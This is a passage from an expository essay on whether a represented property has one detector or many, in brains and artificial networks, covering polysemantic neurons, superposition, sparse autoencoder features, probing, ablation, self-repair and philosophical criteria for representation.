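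Functionality comes closest to requiring a single detector. A response is functional if later processes that rely on information about the feature get that information from it. A very strict reading of this could mean that every such process must depend on the same response, so a duplicate would have no function. The tests for functionality are less strict and measure whether intervening on a response changes what is available to later processes, such as a report of which way something is moving. A region that merely picks up stray activity from the real detector fails because nothing uses its signal, even if it is the only other region that carries the information.

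Pohl and colleagues also explicitly allow for duplicate representations. If a response tracks an event's location when a person sees the event but not when they hear it, Pohl and colleagues don't conclude that the response fails to represent location, because the visual and auditory systems may each represent location independently. This case closely resembles Artiga and Sebastián's example of the moving object.

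Researchers sometimes compare responses, because in many experiments they start with a feature and search the brain for whatever represents it. But finding a region that represents faces isn't evidence that no other region does.

### What makes two patterns the same vehicle

To count detectors, we must be able to tell when two patterns of activity are the same vehicle. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that neuroscientists have no principled way to do this. He is arguing against the view, held by Egan among others, that vehicles are real even if their contents depend partly on the interests of whoever is explaining the brain. The usual evidence that a vehicle is real is that researchers can find it again at another time, in another brain or with another instrument. But no two patterns are exactly alike, so researchers can only find a similar pattern, and it is unclear which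 similarities matter. The patterns might need to match in which cells are active, how the cells are connected or where they send their signals. Even for one cell, the vehicle could be a single spike, a sequence of spikes or a firing rate.

In practice, researchers ignore most of the differences by smoothing sequences of spikes, averaging over many electrodes or treating an active cluster as a unit. Mace calls this coarse-graining and suggests four aims for it, adapted from a proposal Shea made for artificial networks. A type of pattern should identify a property that lets the mechanism do its job, leave out the details of particular cells and occasions, be recognisable in other systems that do the same job, and help explain how the system performs the task. Mace thinks this justifies what neuroscientists do but doesn't show that vehicles are real, since coarse-graining might lump different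 vehicles together or leave out details that matter to the brain.

Some of the boundaries are certainly conventional. Waydo and colleagues' mean estimate rose from 0.54% to 1.2%, or from about 5 million cells to about 12 million, only because they counted a response at three standard deviations above the usual level instead of five.

The four orientation cells have a similar problem. Halving an edge's contrast halves all four firing rates. If a vehicle is an exact set of rates, each level of contrast produces a different vehicle for the same orientation, so the group contains an unlimited number of detectors instead of one. If the vehicle is the ratio between the two differences in rate, there is only one. But the obvious reason to choose the ratio is that it tracks orientation, and a theory that uses vehicles to explain content can't select the vehicles by their content.

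A better reason would be that some later stage responds to the ratio and ignores the rest. The ratio would then be a vehicle for that consumer whether or not anyone had worked out what it represents. This answers part of Mace's worry, because which differences matter to a consumer is a fact about the brain, though researchers often can't establish it with present instruments. But it doesn't yield a single list of vehicles. The four rates add up to 80 at full contrast and 40 at half contrast, whatever the edge's orientation. A second consumer that responded to their sum would get information about contrast from the same four cells, and for that consumer the edges at 20° and 160° would produce the same vehicle.

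## Which part of an artificial network is the detector

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network exactly and as often as they like, so they avoid most of the practical difficulties that neuroscientists face. They still disagree about which parts of the network to count as vehicles. The main candidates are single neurons, directions, and the features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds. The same network can seem to have one detector for a property, many, or none, depending on which of these they choose.

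Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, one for each unit. A direction is a weighted combination of those units, and the reading along it is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its unit's weight. A single unit is the simplest kind of direction, with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for every other.

### Neurons with unrelated triggers

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses several AI agents to explain neurons, sorts the inputs that activate a neuron into clusters and explains each cluster separately.

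Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to several concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour with respect to each of them. This excludes a neuron that fires at cars, among other things, if nothing later in the network depends on its response to cars.

A polysemantic neuron is a poor sign of any one of its triggers. Suppose that 10% of pictures show a cat, a different 10% show a car, and the neuron fires at 90% of each and at nothing else. Cats and cars are then equally likely causes of its firing, and a cat is present only half the times it fires. The network may still tell the two apart if another neuron fires at cats and dogs but not at cars. A combination of neurons can distinguish things that no single neuron can, as with the orientation cells in the visual cortex. This is a reason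 to look for detectors among directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

In layers that only compute weighted sums, single units aren't candidates for the detector. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that someone could mix the values of such a layer's units together and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing. The network would give the same outputs, but its units would respond to different things, so there is no point in asking what any one of them detects. One example is a language model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Other layers apply a function to each unit separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Mixing those units would change what the network computes, and Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for them.

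### Five directions in a plane

A layer with 1,000 units has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 1,000 properties if their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network received a list of properties, each of which was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress the list into fewer units and then reconstruct it. When the properties were common, a network with two units represented only the two most important of five properties, at right angles, but it represented all five when they were rare.

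The five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart. A property at strength 1 produces a reading along any direction equal to the cosine of the angle between them. That is about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. With the properties labelled A to E in order around the circle, some of the readings are:

| Present | Along A | Along B | Along C | Along D | Along E |
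|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When A is present alone, the readings along B and E also rise. If each property is present 1% of the time, a positive reading along B usually means that A, B or C is present, so it raises the probability of A from 1% to about 33%. The readings along A, B and E therefore all indicate A.

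The last step in these networks can remove the overlap by subtracting a fixed threshold from each reading before applying ReLU. If it subtracts 0.31, the reading along A falls to 0.69 and the other four become zero. The network therefore has three indicators of A before this step and one after it.

The threshold fails when certain properties occur together. A and C at full strength produce the same activations as B at a strength of 0.62. After the threshold, the outputs for A and C are zero and the output for B is positive, even though A and C are present and B is absent. No other way of reading the two units could avoid this error, because the activations are identical in both cases. Superposition therefore suits rare properties. If each of the five properties is present 1% of the time, independently and at full strength, each output misses its property about 2% of the times it is present.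 This rises to 38% if each property is present half the time.

The number of possible detectors is also unlimited, because every direction less than 90° from A's gives a positive reading when A is present. Tilting A's direction 10° away from B produces one that reads 0.98 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.47 for E. With a threshold of 0.2, the tilted direction would respond to A and E, while A's own would respond to A, B and E. The tilted direction would then be the better sign of A, so under the best-detector condition A's own direction would not represent A. It is more sensible to choose among these directions by looking at the next layer, whose weights and thresholds make it respond to some directions and not others.

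It remains uncertain how much superposition there is in large language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which researchers observe, from superposition, a hypothesis that may explain them. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every property its own.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

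If a layer represents more properties than it has units, researchers have to find the directions that represent them without knowing in advance what the properties are. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a small number of active features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

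To train an autoencoder, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text and records the activations h at one place in it. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

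The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, so that most of z is zero for any input. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values in z. Each position in z is a feature. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights give the direction it adds to the reconstruction. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers look at the text that activates it most, often with the help of another language model.

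Many of these autoencoder features respond to far fewer unrelated properties than neurons do, but several features often respond to the same property. Barez and colleagues describe duplicate features, which encode the same or similar concepts, point in similar directions and tend to be active together. They treat duplication as a failure of the autoencoder because it may make some features redundant.

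If each autoencoder feature counts as a detector, feature splitting makes the number of detectors depend on the size of the autoencoder. A small autoencoder may have a single feature for the word "bank", while a larger one has a feature for investment banks and another for river banks. The model is the same in both cases, so a researcher's choice of autoencoder size can't determine whether the model has one detector for "bank" or two narrower ones.

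Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs that the general one should detect. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for starting with S and one for everything else about the word. Two features with an activation of 1 each can reconstruct the sum perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two vectors can also do so with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

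Barez and colleagues conclude that absorption makes the general feature an unreliable detector. They are right about its forward probability, because the feature misses some words that start with S. But its backward probability can still be 1, if only words that start with S activate it. The backward probability is also 1 for the feature for "short" and for a feature dedicated to any other word that starts with S. All these features indicate an initial S perfectly, so none is uniquely best, and the best-detector condition would imply that nothing represents that property.

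Features split more often in TopK autoencoders than in ReLU autoencoders, according to a benchmark cited by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They found no absorption in the autoencoders they trained, but they warn that the available test may not suit the kind of layer they studied.

### Autoencoders that disagree

Paulo and Belrose wanted to know whether autoencoders uncover a single true set of features. They trained two on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. An algorithm paired the features of one with those of the other, and a pair counted as shared if both its encoder directions and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (That allows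 an angle of about 46°, which is still close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles.)

Only 42% of the features passed this test. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Two larger autoencoders, trained from different seeds on the much bigger Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

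Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. But its counterpart in the other autoencoder had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, that they trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features recurred nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller autoencoders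 agree more.

Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tend to respond to surface details, such as punctuation and fragments of words.

Although the unstable features differ from one autoencoder to the next, together they cover much the same region of the space of possible activations. Suppose the region has three dimensions. One autoencoder could have a feature along each of three perpendicular axes, while another has a feature that points equally along all three. That feature's cosine similarity with each axis is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it matches none of them, even though it lies in the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement between autoencoders. If so, the region as a whole is a better candidate for the vehicle than any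 one direction in it.

A plausible description of a feature isn't good evidence that the model uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders produced features with plausible descriptions even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a set of features as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may reconstruct the activations equally well. In the pentagon, for example, if A and C are both present at full strength, a sparsity penalty will favour the incorrect description of the activations as B at 0.62.

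### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. His estimates for Qwen3-32B, a large open model, appear in *I Can See Everything*, a blog post that quotes the essay at length. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

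Cammarata helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous as an example of a neuron with unrelated triggers, but he now thinks it responds to a V shape that a cat's face shares with the front of a car. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires at foxes' faces and pool tables, but not at a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

This is the disjunction problem again, and Cammarata solves it by redescribing the triggers as a single trigger. Redescription by itself proves little, because any set of triggers will fit some description. "V shape" is a better description than most because it also explains why the neuron responds to pool tables and not to snails, but it doesn't settle what the neuron represents. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say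 that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

Other neurons are harder to describe by one property. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, meaning that a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each related to an earlier one. The neuron's three triggers developed from one another, but it doesn't meet the sole-cause condition for any of them. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

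In 2023, while working at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference, but a looser definition of "one meaning" might explain part of it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found neurons more useful than their reputation suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons describe a language model's workings as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Barez and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a model's representations are easier to interpret in its neuron layers, which usually have many more units than the residual stream.

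Even if individual neurons are easy to interpret, there can still be superposition elsewhere in the network. Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has 6,400 neurons, and each neuron adds its own direction to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another, so many of a layer's 6,400 directions must overlap in the stream, even if every neuron has a different function.

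A neuron that detects only one property need not be the only neuron that detects it. The 90% estimate is about how many things drive each pole, so it would be the same if every neuron had a duplicate. The residual stream makes duplicates likely, because what one layer adds to it remains available to later layers, and neurons in several of them can respond to the same information. Some training methods also encourage duplicates, such as dropout, which silences a random selection of units at each training step. If dropout silences 20% of units, a network with one detector for a property loses it at 20% of steps, a network with two loses both at only 4%, and a network with three loses them all at less than 1%.

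Even a complete list of single neurons could leave out some vehicles. Nanda worries that explaining part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The joint firing would then have a content that neither neuron has alone.

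### Whether every concept has its own direction

Researchers looking for features often work as if every concept a model uses had its own direction. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith argued that finding many such directions doesn't justify this assumption. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish the strong hypothesis that directions are the best way to describe how a model represents every concept from the weak hypothesis that this is true of some concepts.

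One of Smith's reasons is that models may build concepts out of parts. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough autoencoder could learn nine features, one for each combination, and a researcher would then count nine detectors in a model that has six.

Smith also thinks that a model can have an ability without representing what the ability involves. A chess program might always move its knights legally because of many separate dispositions, with no internal state that stands for the rule. In other cases, a state may exist but have nothing in the input to detect. An ordinary computer program often counts how many times it has repeated a step, and a language model could do something similar. Looking for the text that activates such a counter would be a poor way to find out what it does.

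Language provides evidence for the point about parts. To understand "cats chase dogs", a model has to represent which animal is chasing. It could have a separate direction for each word in each position, but with 10,000 words and 10 positions it would need 100,000 directions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider this unlikely. In their account, the model has one vector for each word and one for each position, or 10,010 in this example. It combines each word's vector with the vector for its position by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, then adds the results for all the words to represent the whole sentence.

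McCoy and colleagues tested the idea by fitting a formula of this kind to a network's representations and then replacing them with its output. The network's behaviour remained largely unchanged. The formula also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even when they had fitted it only to sentences with "scientist" in other positions. The network still has a direction for scientist-as-subject, but that direction is a product of shared parts, so the model did not have to learn it separately.

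One reply to Smith is that dedicated directions are easy to find, but this doesn't answer his objection to the strong hypothesis. Researchers have used autoencoders to find millions of candidate directions, and some of them affect what a model does. For instance, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made one model keep mentioning the bridge. Smith already accepts that many concepts have directions, so these findings support only the weak hypothesis.

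Finding a direction for a concept does not show that it is the only one. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues warn that it may be one of several representations of refusal, which could be spread across many layers and components.

### A measure of ambiguity

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) measures how far a network's own structure determines what its parts represent. The idea comes from the philosophy of consciousness. A string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it, but Lässig argues that the brain state of someone who sees a red square couldn't equally be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig measures ambiguity with the conditional entropy H(I|R), which is the uncertainty, in bits, about the interpretation I that remains once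 we know the representation R. It is zero if R has only one possible interpretation.

Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each received signals from 50 other neurons. Lässig then shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for without showing the network any digits, using only a table of how similar each output neuron's incoming weights were to those of the other nine. Lässig averaged the tables from 5 networks whose labels were known. For each of 10 test networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 orders of the output neurons to find the one whose table was closest to the average. In a separate test, another network learned to identify the neurons from 800 labelled examples of such networks.

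| Training of the digit networks | Correct by matching tables | Correct by learned decoder | Remaining uncertainty (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 20% dropout | 100% | about 75% | 0 bits |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% | 2.9 bits |
| None | 12% | 10% | 3.3 bits |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time and leave 3.3 bits of uncertainty. The bounds in the last column follow from the matching accuracy A by Fano's inequality:

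H(I|R) ≤ h(A) + (1 − A) log₂ 9

Here h(A) is the entropy of an event with probability A. The networks with dropout recognised digits no better than the standard ones, so a network can do its task equally well whether its structure is more or less ambiguous.

Matching depends on the structure of the whole group of neurons. When Lässig used only two output neurons from the dropout networks, matching did no better than chance, because the similarity between two neurons is the same whichever comes first. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as the number of neurons increased to ten.

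The result doesn't mean that dropout makes representations less ambiguous in general. When Lässig tried to decode how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, the decoder explained 84% of the variation in standard networks and 70% in networks with dropout. The matching also relies on some context, since whoever does it already knows that the ten neurons stand for ten digits.

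On a causal theory, a neuron with a low score can still have definite content. An output neuron in a standard network fires mainly at one digit, and a causal theorist would use that fact to say what it represents. Lässig deliberately leaves such facts out to ask how much can be learned from the connections alone. A low score could also reflect a weak decoder. On the networks with dropout, the learned decoder was right only 75% of the time, although the tables contained enough information for matching to be right every time.

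An H(I|R) of zero means that each neuron has only one interpretation, but several neurons could still represent the same digit. Lässig's matching method assumes this doesn't happen and assigns each of the ten digits to exactly one neuron. To check that assumption, we would need H(R|I), the uncertainty about which neuron we are looking at once we know what it represents. If a network had two equally clear output neurons for each digit, H(I|R) would still be zero, but H(R|I) would be 1 bit.

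## Testing what a network represents when several parts carry the same information

Two neurons may both indicate the digit 7 even though the network uses only one of them to produce its answer. The two standard tests for what a network represents are probing, which shows what information its activations carry, and intervention, which shows how its output changes when someone alters those activations. Duplicated information can make both tests misleading, mostly by making a network seem not to use information that it does use.

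### Probing

Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that it seems natural to think a language model performs linguistic tasks by representing linguistic properties. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict such a property from the model's activations. For example, to find out if a layer carries information about whether a subject is singular or plural, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records the layer's activations, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest.

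A successful probe sets a minimum on the mutual information between the activations and the property. For example, if half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the uncertainty about grammatical number is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

In the best-known example, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). Probes could then predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

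This doesn't prove that the model itself tracks the board. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello during its own training to compute the board from that list. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes between claiming that a property is readable from a layer and claiming that later layers use it.

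### Intervention

To test whether a network uses information, researchers change its activations and observe the output. They can ablate a part by setting its activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they had on an unrelated input. They can also edit the activations to what they would be if the property were different. When Li and colleagues edited the Othello model's activations so that the probes decoded a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probes found.

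An edit that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) imagine a layer that holds two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. Later layers use only the first copy, but a probe learns to read only the second. A researcher who relies on the probe will edit the second copy, see no change in the output and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammar.

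They found signs of such copies in BERT, a language model from 2018. They split each word's 768 activations at one layer into two halves and estimated how much information each half carried about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The figures are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
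| Trained to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the halves carried entirely different information, together they would carry at least the sum of their separate amounts. In the original model that sum is 4.8 nats, but the estimate for the two together is only 2.7, so at least 2.1 nats appear in both halves.

Tucker and colleagues trained probes with a random selection of their inputs blanked out at each step, so that a probe could not depend on a single copy of the information. Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no sign that the question-answering model used grammar, but edits guided by the new probes had a clear effect. Given "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", the model's answer shifted towards the grammatical reading that the edit favoured. The new probes were worse at predicting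 grammar than the ordinary ones, so greater accuracy does not explain their success.

In the models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit made with the same method changed predictions by more than 1%. This negative result is more convincing than one from ordinary probes, but the models could still be using a form of the information that these probes miss.

### Ablating one copy at a time

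Ablation has a similar weakness, even when a researcher knows where both copies are. Suppose a network flags pictures of dogs, and detectors A and B can each pick out every dog. The table gives the share of dogs that each of four networks flags.

| How the network works | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses only A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Either A or B is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
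| It needs both A and B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B is silent unless A is ablated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If either of two detectors, A and B, is enough on its own, ablating one at a time suggests that the network uses neither. The same problem arises when either of two states can make an animal hide. Ablating both detectors corrects this mistake, but it gives the same results if B is only a backup that switches on when A fails. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to check whether B is active while A is working.

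Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A model with 1,024 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, has 523,776 pairs of heads and more than 178 million groups of three. If three heads carry the same information, testing all the pairs will still miss them.

Researchers can ablate larger groups instead. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes such a test of whether a model's recovery from corrupted inputs depends on particular heads. The test ablates random groups of four, six or all eight heads in each layer, with three samples for each size. This is much better than removing one head at a time, but there is only about a 50% chance that at least one of the three groups of four includes both members of a given pair. Ablating all eight removes both but doesn't reveal which heads mattered. And because the test treats each layer separately,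 a backup in a later layer can still take over.

### Backups in language models

Language models have backups of this kind. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coat to". Three heads are mainly responsible for copying "Anna" to the output, but if a researcher ablates those three, other heads compensate.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the compensation comes from two sources. Backup heads, which also copy names, attend more to the right name once the main three are removed. Negative heads, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have favoured, attend less to it and so lower its score less.

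McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared how much it directly added to the score of the model's answer with how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation may also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

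In one case, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Across the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. So if a layer added 2 points to an answer's score, ablating it would lower the score by only about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backups, but this model was trained without dropout.

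Ablating whole layers is a coarse test, and factual prompts cover only a small part of what a model does. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it removes that contribution but lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

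Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. For some words there was almost none, and for others the score of the right word rose after the ablation. Testing a single sentence therefore does not reliably show whether a head has a backup.

Some self-repair happens without a second detector. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to a step that rescales the model's running total before producing the output. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the right word's score is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 points. If the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2% when the head is removed, the score becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has responded to anything in the text.

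A backup head that copies the same name is a good candidate for a second vehicle with the same content. A negative head that suppresses less is a weaker candidate, since it may be responding to what earlier heads did, and the rescaling step isn't a candidate. Self-repair is a reason to distrust a single ablation, but the amount of self-repair doesn't measure how many duplicates a network has.

### Erasing a property

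Some researchers try to remove all information about a property from a layer. In iterative null space projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020), they train a linear probe to predict the property, delete the directions it uses, and repeat on what is left until no linear probe succeeds.

Removing information from a layer can take several rounds of training a probe and deleting what it reads, because more than one activation may carry that information. Suppose a layer has four activations, and the first two are both +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. If the first probe reads only the first activation, deleting it leaves the second, which a new probe can read just as well. Deleting the second activation too removes the remaining copy.

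Suppose the other two activations have the same sign for plural subjects (both +1 or both −1, equally often) and opposite signs for singular ones. A linear probe trained in the usual way on these two will give even odds for every subject, so the procedure stops. But their product is +1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one, and a non-linear probe can learn this. Real models can behave the same way. Harding reports that Ravfogel and colleagues could still predict a property with a non-linear probe after they had erased it linearly.

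How much this remainder matters is unclear, because a network may not be able to use everything a non-linear probe can read. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no case in which a pretrained large language model relies on a non-linear representation of this sort. But some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences do rely on one, using a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position.

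Erasure can also remove too much, because deleting one property's direction damages any other properties whose directions overlap with it in superposition. If the output then gets worse, the loss of the erased property may not be the reason.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's argument

Goldstein and Levinstein use results like these to argue that language models have internal representations of the world. They take conditions from several philosophical theories and argue that language models meet each one. Probes show that activations carry information, and successful edits show that this information affects the output. They also cite evidence about structure, such as Patel and Pavlick's finding that GPT-3 could match numerical codes to shades of blue after seeing examples only of red shades and their codes. For theories that rely on function, they argue that training selects a model's weights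 much as evolution selects traits.

Editing tests don't assume that only one part of a network carries the information. If editing some activations changes the Othello model's moves in the expected way, the model uses those activations, even if it has another record of the board elsewhere. Duplicates could cause this kind of test to miss a representation, but they couldn't cause it to detect one that isn't there. Redundancy is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who concludes that a model doesn't represent something from the fact that an edit had no effect.

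Their argument is more vulnerable on content. They write that if a probe can almost always tell from a system's activations whether a cat is present, the activations likely represent the cat. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply to a different claim, that models grow more alike as they improve, but their objection applies here too. The activations may correlate equally well with something else that goes with cats, which is the disjunction problem again. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more chance correlations between activations and properties. Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the vehicles, show what these do inside the model and explain how they contribute to its successes and failures. Those requirements allow a property to have more than one vehicle.

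### Harding's criteria

Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The criteria themselves allow any number of patterns to represent the same property.

Testing whether the system uses the information is more demanding, because a researcher has to reduce how much any plausible probe can recover about the property while leaving other properties roughly as they were. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information. For instance, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about grammatical number, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A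 shift from "is" to "was" would not count as evidence, because tense is a different property.

Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting the suspected error in the representation and checking whether the model's mistake goes away. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If a researcher edits the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the model had probably misrepresented the word as a verb.

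Harding deals with copies inside the pattern by including every plausible probe. In Tucker and colleagues' example, a researcher would have to remove both copies before drawing a conclusion. Harding recommends Tucker and colleagues' probes as one way to approximate this.

Copies outside the pattern are still a problem for Harding's definition, by which a system uses the information in a pattern if and only if removing that information makes the output worse. A pattern might be the activations at one layer and one word. If another word's activations carry the same information and either is enough, removing it from one place won't affect the output, so the system counts as using neither copy. The definition therefore assumes that nothing outside the pattern can make up for the lost information. This assumption is weaker than requiring a sole detector, since it allows a duplicate that the network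 never uses, but the definition still gives the wrong answer for the network in which either A or B is enough.

Harding recognises that backups can "wash out" the effect of an edit, and suggests measuring the edit's effect on each later layer's predictions instead of only on the final output. This would help if the backup acts several layers later. If the two copies work side by side, it is better to test one while the other is disabled.

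Some later papers change the criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion and objects that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general. Tying it to a task does help with duplicates, though, because if a model uses copy A to choose verbs and copy B to answer questions, each copy can represent number for its own task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps versions of the information and use criteria but, because it is about beliefs, adds coherence and uniformity. Uniformity comes closest to requiring a single vehicle, since it concerns whether a model encodes truth in the same way across different subjects, but a model could still have two encodings of truth that were each uniform.

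### Causal abstraction

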